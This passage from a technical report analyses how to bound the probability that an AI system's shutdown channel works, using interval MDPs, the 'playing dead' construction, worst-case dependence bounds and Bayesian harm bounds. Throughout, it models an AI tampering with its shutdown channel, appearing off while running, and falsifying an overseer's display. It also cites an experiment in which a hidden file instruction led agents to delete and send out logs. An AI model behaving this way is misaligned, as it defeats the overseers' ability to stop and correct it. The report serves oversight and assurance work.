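Guaranteeing a probability of at least 0.98 takes about 44,000 orders. No number of orders can guarantee 0.99 at these frequencies, because the estimate is 0.989. From `fault`, 1,000 observations per row guarantee only 0.753.

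Much of this looseness arises because the radius allows an error of 0.054 in any outcome, even one observed in only 1% of cases. For an overseer concerned with one rare event, an exact interval for that event's rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a tighter bound. Of the 1,000 orders, 910 either stopped or lost the system, and 10 of those lost it. If the three rows share the 5% chance of error equally, the exact interval supports a shutdown probability of at least about 0.979 from `alarm`, compared with 0.929 using the radius.

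Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a grid of 49 cells with nine unsafe cells in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged episodes, they built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072. The true worst-case risk was 0.009, and an adversarial agent reached an unsafe cell in about 1% of its episodes. They then repeated the procedure with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time. However, the filter blocked 50.5% of the available actions, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every observation.

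In their simulated file system, they compared the robust filter with a simpler one that treats the observed frequencies as exact. The well-behaved agent's logs contained no harmful sequence of actions, so the simpler filter gave harm a probability of zero and blocked nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. The robust filter treated the missing observations as unknown and blocked 4.2% of the available actions, and the adversary caused no harm.

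Finally, they ran seven controllers through the robust filter: the well-behaved scripted agent and three small language models at two settings each. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes, depending on the controller. With it, they caused no harm in any of the 1,050 episodes, so their average rate of harm is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. The largest model completed its task in 55.3% of episodes both with and without the filter.

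The experiments support the claim that one filter can serve many agents, but they use two small environments that Baheri and Wei built themselves. Treating the stop order as an ordinary row, as in the table, avoids assuming that a halt always works, but the result still depends on a complete list of next states.

### Transitions that the model leaves out

Intervals cover only the transitions in the model. If the model has no transition from `alarm` to `lost`, the probability of eventual shutdown from `alarm` is 1 as long as the probability of success has a positive lower bound, however wide the other intervals are.

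One remedy is to list every state as a possible outcome of every action. Baheri and Wei note that this keeps their guarantee valid and only widens the radius. For the shutdown channel, it means allowing that a system in `fault` might break the channel while appearing to carry on. Even if 1,000 observations of `carry_on` contain no such case, the worst case moves 0.054 of probability from `alarm` to `lost` at every step, and the guaranteed probability of shutdown from `fault` falls from 0.753 to 0.677. With 100,000 observations per row, the guaranteed probability is 0.884 with or without the extra outcome.

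Another approach is to calculate how probable an overlooked route to `lost` would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose that each step from `fault` or `alarm` has an extra probability ε of leading to `lost`, taken from the probability of staying in the same state. Then Pmin from `fault` is 0.5/(0.55 + ε) × 0.9/(0.91 + ε), and a requirement of at least 0.89 holds if ε is below about 0.0035. This gives an expert a specific threshold to dispute, though it doesn't show that the real probability is below it.

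The opposite mistake is to include a transition that the real system lacks. Suppose the system always carries on, and the modeller gives the overseer a one-in-a-million chance per step of regaining control in `lost`. The probability of eventual shutdown then rises from 0.989 to 1. An error this small has almost no effect on the probability of shutdown by a deadline.

A modeller who isn't sure that a transition exists can give its probability an interval from zero to some positive limit. For transitions into `lost`, the zero lower bound doesn't affect the minimum, because the worst case uses the upper limit. For a transition that shutdown depends on, it can change the result greatly. Suppose the probability that the overseer notices a system that carries on lies between 0 and 0.4. In the worst case it is zero, so the overseer never notices and Pmin from `fault` is 0. If the lower bound is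 0.001 instead, the overseer eventually notices, and Pmin without a deadline is again 0.899. With a deadline of five steps, the two lower bounds give 0 and about 0.004, a much more sensible difference for such a small change in the bound.

Zero lower bounds also invalidate the usual methods, because the graph search that precedes value iteration would wrongly treat the overseer as always able to notice the system. Suilen and colleagues therefore define interval MDPs so that every transition is either impossible or has a positive lower bound, and He and Parker impose the same condition on their games.

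In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if it meets this condition and unstable otherwise. They study a broad class of temporal requirements that includes everything expressible in LTL, such as "whenever there is an alarm, the system is off later". For an ordinary MDP, a tool can check such a requirement by finding the states from which success is certain and computing the probability of reaching them. They show that this method also works for stable interval MDPs, but not for unstable ones.

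In the counterexample, a player can guarantee a 2/3 probability of satisfying the requirement, but at most a 1/3 probability of reaching a state where success is certain. An opponent who sets the probabilities can keep the player out of those states by repeatedly sending the run back to an earlier state. But a run that returns forever also satisfies the requirement, so the shortcut of computing only the probability of reaching those states underestimates the player's chances. Checking an unstable model therefore requires solving a full game between the policy and the choice of probabilities.

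Bahmani and colleagues implemented algorithms that handle only stable models, the largest of which had about 15 million transitions. They argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. That is true of the learned model, but the real system may have transitions that nobody has observed, and in a shutdown channel these may well include the transitions into `lost`.

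### Small changes and "playing dead"

An overseer who has good reason to think that a system accepts shutdown in one setting may want to know whether it will do so in a slightly different one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two theorems about this in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. Both use an MDP with a set of safe states, such as being shut down, that the agent can't leave.

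The first theorem concerns agents that come close to maximising a known reward. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its expected total reward is less than ε below the maximum. Gunter and colleagues call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average. They measure the distance between two MDPs by comparing their states. Two states are close if each action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. The theorem is that for every (N, ε)-safe MDP there is a positive number δ such that any MDP within distance δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them.

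The "playing dead" example shows that the isolation condition is essential. It adds a state that looks almost exactly like the shut-down state. An agent in this new state receives a tiny reward, and at each step it stays there with probability 1 − δ or returns to activity with probability δ. Every transition that led to shutdown now leads to this state instead. The new MDP is very close to the old one, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches the real shut-down state.

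Gunter and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive, but their construction no longer has a transition to the real shut-down state, so no policy could reach it, whatever the agent's goal. The example shows that a state can be almost indistinguishable from "off" without being off. The server that restarts stopped processes with probability 0.001 per step enters such a state after a shutdown, and someone who watches it for 100 steps has a 90% chance of seeing no restart.

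The theorem has other limits, most of which Gunter and colleagues point out. It guarantees that a suitable δ exists, but δ may be too small to cover any realistic change. An agent may also resist for a while before it shuts down. If every transition in an MDP has a 1/N chance of leading to shutdown, the MDP is "safe" in this sense, because the agent shuts down within N steps on average whatever it does. The theorem also applies only if someone knows the reward that the agent pursues.

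The second theorem drops the reward and takes a fixed policy, such as a particular language model. A state includes the model's internal numerical representation of its input, and a slightly different prompt moves the state slightly. The theorem limits how fast the probability of eventually reaching a safe state can fall as the MDP changes. If the change is small enough, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

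B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states that are not yet safe but can still lead to safety. This eigenvalue is close to 1 if the agent tends to stay among those states for a long time.

For the running example under "always carry on", λ is 0.8 and B is 5 × 6 = 30. If the transition probabilities change by 0.001 in total, and this is small enough for the bound to apply, the probability of shutdown falls by less than 0.03. The largest possible fall is about 0.0025, so the bound is valid but about twelve times larger than it needs to be. For a channel in which the overseer notices misbehaviour only once in a thousand steps, λ is 0.999 and B is about a million, so the bound is useful only for tiny changes.

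Gunter and colleagues also expect the bound to weaken as language models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two are further apart. An overseer with access to the model can at least measure this distance. An overseer who runs the worst-case check of an MDP needs neither theorem to cover a change in the system's behaviour, because the check already includes every policy. The theorems are relevant when an overseer wants to rely on the system's good behaviour instead.

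### Failures that happen together

When two stop switches each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 if their failures are independent, but 0.01 if they always fail together. If a model wrongly assumes independence and multiplies the two values, putting intervals around each value would not reveal the error.

Whatever the relationship between two events with probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur is at most the smaller of p and q, and the probability that at least one occurs is at most p + q. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. A requirement of at least 0.999 probability that one or both switches work is met if the switches fail independently, but not in the worst case. It is also not met if a shared cause, such as a power failure, accounts for more than about 9% of each switch's failures.

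*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* extends these limits to long chains of events. In its worked example, an agent tries to remove confidential data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is confidential with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is confidential with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the agent leaks data with probability 0.272. In the worst case, the removal fails only when the first file is confidential and never when the second is. The probability of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that assumed independence would allow this action even if it were set to block any action with a risk of 0.3 or more.

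To find the worst case, the method lists every combination of true and false facts and treats the probability of each combination as an unknown. It then finds the values that maximise the probability of a violation while matching the known probability of each fact. For a shutdown channel with two switches, the facts could be that the overseer misses the alarm (probability 0.02) and that each switch fails (0.01 each). These three facts give eight combinations, and shutdown fails if the overseer misses the alarm or both switches fail. The probability of failure is 0.03 in the worst case, compared with 0.0201 if the facts are independent. A requirement that shutdown succeed with probability at least 0.975 is therefore met under independence but not in the worst case.

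Even 30 facts give about a billion combinations, so a faster version tracks only single facts and pairs. Its answer may be higher than the true worst case but never lower. A user who knows that two facts are independent, or that one makes the other more or less likely, can add this as a constraint to tighten the bound.

Dependence also affects repeated attempts. The same paper points out that if a tool misses something in a file once, it will miss it again, so running it twice doesn't reduce the risk. Repeated stop orders can fail in the same way. Suppose nine machines in ten obey the first order and the tenth never obeys any. First orders then succeed 90% of the time, as in the running example, but the overseer eventually stops the system with probability 0.9 instead of 0.989. To tell this case from the running example, the overseer needs records of whether machines that disobeyed a first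 order obeyed a second.

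## What a threshold can tell a decision-maker

The thresholds used so far, such as 0.95 and 0.98, are round numbers with no justification behind them. An overseer can derive a better one from the number of failures that would be acceptable:

1 − p = tolerated losses per year / alarms per year

Suppose there are 50 alarms a year and the overseer tolerates one lost channel in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Each shutdown may then fail with probability at most 0.1/50 = 0.002, so p must be at least 0.998. The running example reaches only 0.989 from `alarm`, or about one loss every 1.8 years. Reaching 0.998 would require reducing the probability that a stop order leads to `lost` from 0.01 to about 0.0018.

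"One in ten years" is an average. A channel that exactly meets the 0.998 threshold has a 63% chance of at least one loss within ten years. To be 95% sure of no losses in that time, the overseer needs p to be about 0.9999.

The threshold also depends on the scale of deployment. A company that runs 1,000 copies of the system, each with 50 alarms a year, would lose 100 channels a year at 0.998. If it tolerates one loss in ten years across all the copies, it needs a threshold of 0.999998.

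Counting alarms leaves out cases where the system breaks the channel before anyone notices. To include them, the overseer must start from `fault` and divide by the number of episodes of misbehaviour. With 50 episodes a year and a Pmin of 0.899, the worst policy leads to about five lost channels a year. If the overseer splits the permitted 0.002 equally between the two stages, the chance that tampering succeeds must fall from 0.05 to 0.0005 per step, and the chance that an order loses the system must fall from 0.01 to 0.0009. Episodes are harder to count than alarms because some never raise an alarm.

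The same division gives a cost limit for each episode. At 50 episodes a year, an annual limit of 3,000 units of harm gives the earlier limit of 60 per episode.

The modeller shouldn't choose the tolerated loss alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set it, ideally through collective deliberation. They suggest a societal risk curve, which gives the acceptable yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. Such a curve might allow one lost channel in ten years for systems that edit documents, but only one in 10,000 years for systems that control a power grid. If the grid systems raise one alarm a year, their threshold is 0.9999.

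### Industrial reliability bands

Engineers of industrial safety systems derive their targets in much the same way. They estimate the risk without the safety system, compare it with the tolerable risk, and require the system to make up the difference. The standard IEC 61508 sorts the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
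|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ |

Judged by failure on demand, the running example is in SIL 1 when it starts from `alarm`, with a failure probability of 0.011. The derived limit of 0.002 is in SIL 2. From `fault`, the worst-case failure probability is 0.101, so the channel reduces risk by a factor of only 9.9. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes in its guidance on low-integrity functions that a factor of ten or less is commonly termed "sub-SIL".

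This channel has 50 alarms a year, so it belongs in the right-hand column rather than the middle one. According to HSE's *Control systems*, an undated guidance document, engineers use the probability of failure on demand only for systems needed at most once a year. One loss in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just misses SIL 1. The tolerance that looked like SIL 2 is quite lenient by industrial standards, because the channel has so many chances to fail.

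In the same guidance, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. The lowest rate it accepts is one in a hundred, and only after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a person has to decide on each shutdown, even a perfect stop order gives at most 0.99, which is short of 0.998. With the example's stop orders, the result is between 0.890 and 0.979. These figures are too pessimistic if an operator who ignores the first alarm responds to the second, but not if the operator has concluded that the alarm is false.

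To meet a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508, a system must satisfy requirements for its design process as well as a numerical failure target, because a probability calculated from equipment failures doesn't cover mistakes in the design.

### A stop function in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a stop function but sets no numerical threshold for it. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, so the article covers both halves of the shutdown channel. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

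What counts as a "safe state" depends on what the system does. Cutting the power is safe for a system that writes reports, but perhaps not for one that regulates the temperature of a chemical reactor. For the reactor system, the label `off` should apply only when something else has taken over control of the temperature.

Article 9 of the Act comes closer to a numerical requirement. The European Commission's *Article 9* states that systems must be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose, and that the remaining risk must be acceptable. It does not specify the thresholds, so a provider could use one derived from tolerated losses, as long as it sets that threshold before testing.

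Neither article applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms that these dates apply to the part of the Act containing both articles.

### If the model is wrong

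A probability computed from a model is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let S be the event that shutdown succeeds, and A the event that the argument for the computed value is sound. Then

P(S) = P(S | A) · P(A) + P(S | not A) · P(not A)

The model gives only P(S | A), the probability of shutdown if the argument behind the model's result is correct. Suppose that result is 0.989 and the overseer is 90% confident in the argument. The case where the argument is correct contributes 0.9 × 0.989 ≈ 0.890 to the overall probability of shutdown. The case where it is wrong contributes somewhere between 0 and 0.1, because nobody knows how the channel behaves then. The overall probability is therefore between 0.890 and 0.990, and the overseer can rely only on the lower figure.

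No model is exactly right, so a "sound" model can still contain some incorrect numbers. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features with the required precision. For a shutdown requirement, the real probability only has to be at least as high as the computed one.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed matters most when the computed risk is tiny. If a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. The same applies to very high success probabilities. A 0.001 chance of a flaw hardly matters for a channel with a computed success probability of 0.989, but it makes a computed value of 0.999999 almost meaningless.

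Ord and colleagues separate three sources of error: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. They consider an error rate of one in a thousand reasonable for a simple calculation. Checked certificates can remove most of the calculation error from a shutdown verdict, but this may raise overall confidence only slightly. If the overseer is 98% sure of the calculation and 92% sure of the model, perfect calculation raises overall confidence from about 90% to 92%.

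One of their examples of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. A modeller can leave out a transition into `lost` in the same way.

An overseer can reduce the doubt by making a weaker claim. If replacing point estimates with intervals lowers the computed value from 0.989 to 0.977 but raises confidence in it from 90% to 95%, the assured probability rises from 0.890 to 0.928. The overseer can also establish what happens if the model is wrong. If a separate power switch would still stop the system in 90% of those cases, the assured probability with the original point estimates is at least 0.980.

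Ord and colleagues put most weight on independent arguments. Suppose the model and a series of drills each support a probability of at least 0.98, and each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, at least one argument is sound with probability 0.99, and the assured value is 0.970 instead of 0.882. If both arguments assume the system can't recognise a drill, they would both be flawed if that assumption is false, so the second adds little. Having a second team build its own model without seeing the first can therefore help. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one group assess the risk and another try to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of criticism.

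### Acts that have no stable frequency

The running example treats tampering as a free choice because a measured frequency may not hold under other conditions. The system may also learn from earlier attempts, which would make last month's frequency a poor guide to next month's.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had evaluated it for several months. People also adapt to a system when they aren't trying to defeat it. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the cars' safety record would then no longer apply.

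A probability can express how strongly someone believes an event will happen, as well as how often it happens, and in that sense a deliberate act can have one. But the act may depend on the belief. An overseer who thinks tampering is unlikely might read the activity logs once a week instead of every day. A system that knows this has a better chance of tampering unnoticed, so the overseer's estimate may now be too low.

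Treating the act as a free choice and reporting Pmin avoids the estimate, but the bound can be much weaker. From `fault`, the probability of a lost channel is 0.011 if the system never interferes and 0.101 in the worst case. At 50 episodes a year, that means about one loss every two years if it never interferes and about five a year in the worst case. An overseer who has to plan for five may conclude that the system isn't worth running, even though it might never have interfered.

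Pmin covers whether and when the system tampers, but the model still assumes a fixed probability of 0.05 that an attempt succeeds, and a more capable system might succeed more often. Pmin falls to 0.824 if that probability is 0.1 and to 0.495 if it is 0.5. A cautious analyst would use the highest value that experts consider credible, but that can make the bound too weak to be useful.

If Pmin is too harsh to decide anything, the overseer can ask how likely sabotage would have to be to change the decision. Let w be the probability that the system follows the worst policy, and suppose that otherwise it never interferes. The probability of loss is then

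0.011 · (1 − w) + 0.101 · w

A requirement of at least 0.95 holds as long as w is below about 0.43, so two people who estimate w at 0.01 and 0.2 would still agree on the verdict. For a requirement of at least 0.98, the limit on w is 0.10, and they would reach different verdicts. More model checking won't settle that disagreement, so they have to argue about the system itself. This calculation supplements Pmin but doesn't replace it, because a deliberate act can make an estimate of w wrong.

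### Numbers and false confidence

A figure such as 0.989 looks like a measurement, even if three of the inputs were guesses. A manager who sees only the figure can't tell whether the inputs were measured or guessed, and may trust the channel more than one an engineer called "fairly reliable".

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, answers a version of this objection. The probabilities needed in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgement. The shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with such estimates, because doing nothing also carries risks. An overseer who refuses to estimate the reliability of a shutdown channel still has to decide whether to run the system.

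An estimate can rank designs correctly even if its absolute value is wrong. This is a better reason to compute a doubtful number than the previous argument, which doesn't show that the estimate will be good enough to help. Suppose an engineer can halve either the probability that tampering succeeds or the probability that a stop order loses the system, but not both. The first change raises Pmin from 0.899 to 0.942, and the second raises it only to 0.904. In the earlier notation, halving the tampering risk is better whenever b/d exceeds l/o. These ratios are 0.1 and 0.011 in the example, so the ranking would stay the same even if the estimate of b were nine times too high, although the correct Pmin would then be 0.978 instead of 0.899.

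Rankings aren't always this stable. The choice between repeated stop orders and cutting the power changed when the loss probability rose from 0.01 to about 0.028, so the overseer has to check which errors could reverse each ranking.

Writing down the numbers also makes them easier to challenge. A critic can ask where a 0.05 in a model file came from, but has little to argue with if a channel is only described as "fairly reliable". This benefit is lost if the number circulates without the file, which happens in industry too. HSE says that manufacturers now quote SILs for individual components. It advises that these figures come with test intervals and details of fault detection and fault tolerance, and that they don't replace a check of the whole system.

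Dalrymple and colleagues make the wider case for quantitative guarantees. They expect AI systems to become at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which have to meet strict safety standards. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

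The bridges became safer because engineers learned how they carry loads, so they show the value of theory more than the value of numbers. A computed probability for an AI system doesn't supply that kind of understanding. A careful number can also mislead. Dalrymple and colleagues infer from a million test miles without an intervention that a self-driving car probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the rule used for shutdown drills, those miles support only an upper bound of about three failures per million miles at 95% confidence.

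Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in dependable systems, object in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* to the shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They want engineers to assure the whole system in which the AI operates. A shutdown channel fits this approach well because it is mostly monitors, operators and switches, and the claim about it doesn't require the AI to be safe.

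### Bounding harm without the true model

The methods so far start from one model, with or without intervals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a list of theories, any of which might be true. Each theory has a prior probability, which is how plausible it is before any data. Observations raise the probability of theories that predicted them well and lower that of the others. They aim to find an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which one it is.

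Suppose, for example, that three theories start out equally plausible and differ only in the probability that a stop order leads to `lost`. The overseer then observes a series of stop orders, none of which leads to `lost`.

| Loss probability in the theory | At the start | After 50 orders | After 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.582 | 0.709 |
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.287 |
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

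Averaging over the theories after 100 orders gives a loss probability of about 0.004. The second theory still has a probability of 0.287, and if it is true, this average is too low. A bound has to come from the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

Bengio and colleagues rank theories from most to least probable and call a theory "plausible" if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains plausible. With that probability, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is therefore a valid upper bound at every moment, even if the observations depend on each other.

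For 95% confidence in the example, α must be below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167. If α is 0.016, the third theory is still on the list after 50 orders, so the bound is 0.05. After 100 orders the theory is off the list, and the bound is 0.01. A simpler bound from the same paper, which needs no list, is the largest product of a theory's probability and its harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. This bound is 0.17 after 100 orders. With many theories it can exceed 1, and then it doesn't limit the probability of harm at all.

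A third rule applies if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. It multiplies each theory's probability by the harm probability under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. In the example, the bound is 0.01 after both 50 and 100 orders. But the guarantee holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

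The doubt about the model remains, because all of these results assume that the true theory is on the original list with a prior above zero. If no theory on the list includes a way for the system to break the channel unnoticed, no amount of data will add one. But the method requires only one of the many theories to be correct, which is a weaker assumption than that one particular model is correct.

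Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous arms. Even a safeguard that knew the true theory often failed when it allowed actions with up to a 0.1 probability of an explosion. They point out that 25 actions at 0.1 each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The same arithmetic ties the threshold for a shutdown to the number of alarms.

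The method also handles a problem from the shutdown model, that a system can appear to be off while it is still running. One theory might define harm as the system running, and another as the overseer's screen showing it running. Both theories fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the screen. A small enough α very probably keeps both on the list. If the first theory also counts tampering with the screen as harm, the safeguard can reject the first attempt.

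Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computing these probabilities for realistic theories is very hard, and that a neural network would have to approximate them. An agent might then learn to exploit the network's errors. For now, the bound is more useful as a guide to handling several rival models of a shutdown channel than as a working safeguard.

### What to put in a verdict report

A decision-maker needs enough information to see what a verdict depends on and when it stops applying. For the running example, the main entries could be these:

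| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | From `fault`, eventually off with probability at least 0.998; no deadline |
| Source of the threshold | 0.1 lost channels a year, 50 episodes a year |
| Model version | Four-state file with date and checksum; tool, version and solution method; no restarts or copies |
| Who chooses what | The system chooses in `fault` and sees the exact state; the overseer always sends stop orders after an alarm |
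| Pmin | 0.899, or about 5 lost channels a year |
| Robust value | 0.782, or about 11 lost channels a year |
| Break-even values | Tampering succeeds with probability 0.0005 per step and an order loses the system with probability 0.0009 |
| Verdict | Not met |

Break-even values are most useful when they show which numbers have to change together. In this case no single repair is enough. Pmin would be only 0.989 if tampering never succeeded, and 0.909 if stop orders never led to loss of the system. When a requirement passes, the break-even value shows how far off an estimate can be before the verdict changes. For a threshold of 0.89, for example, the earlier limit on successful tampering was 0.0556.

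The report should also give the source of each probability, so that a reader can tell a drill result from an expert's guess. It should state the level of confidence in the model as a whole and at least one reason the model might be wrong.

Expiry conditions are events after which nobody should rely on the verdict until the check is repeated. They include a change to the stop mechanism and a new way for the system to reach its monitors. A new AI model also counts, because its tampering attempts may succeed more often than the assumed rate of 0.05. The verdict also expires if the number of episodes rises well above 50 a year, the figure used to derive the threshold, or if the real channel does something for which the formal model has no transition.

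Losses can also trigger a review. A channel that meets the 0.998 threshold has a 9.5% chance of at least one loss in a year with 50 episodes, but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. One loss is a reason to investigate, and a second in the same year is a strong reason to withdraw the verdict. Even if none of these events occurs, the report needs an end date no later than the next scheduled test of the stop mechanism.
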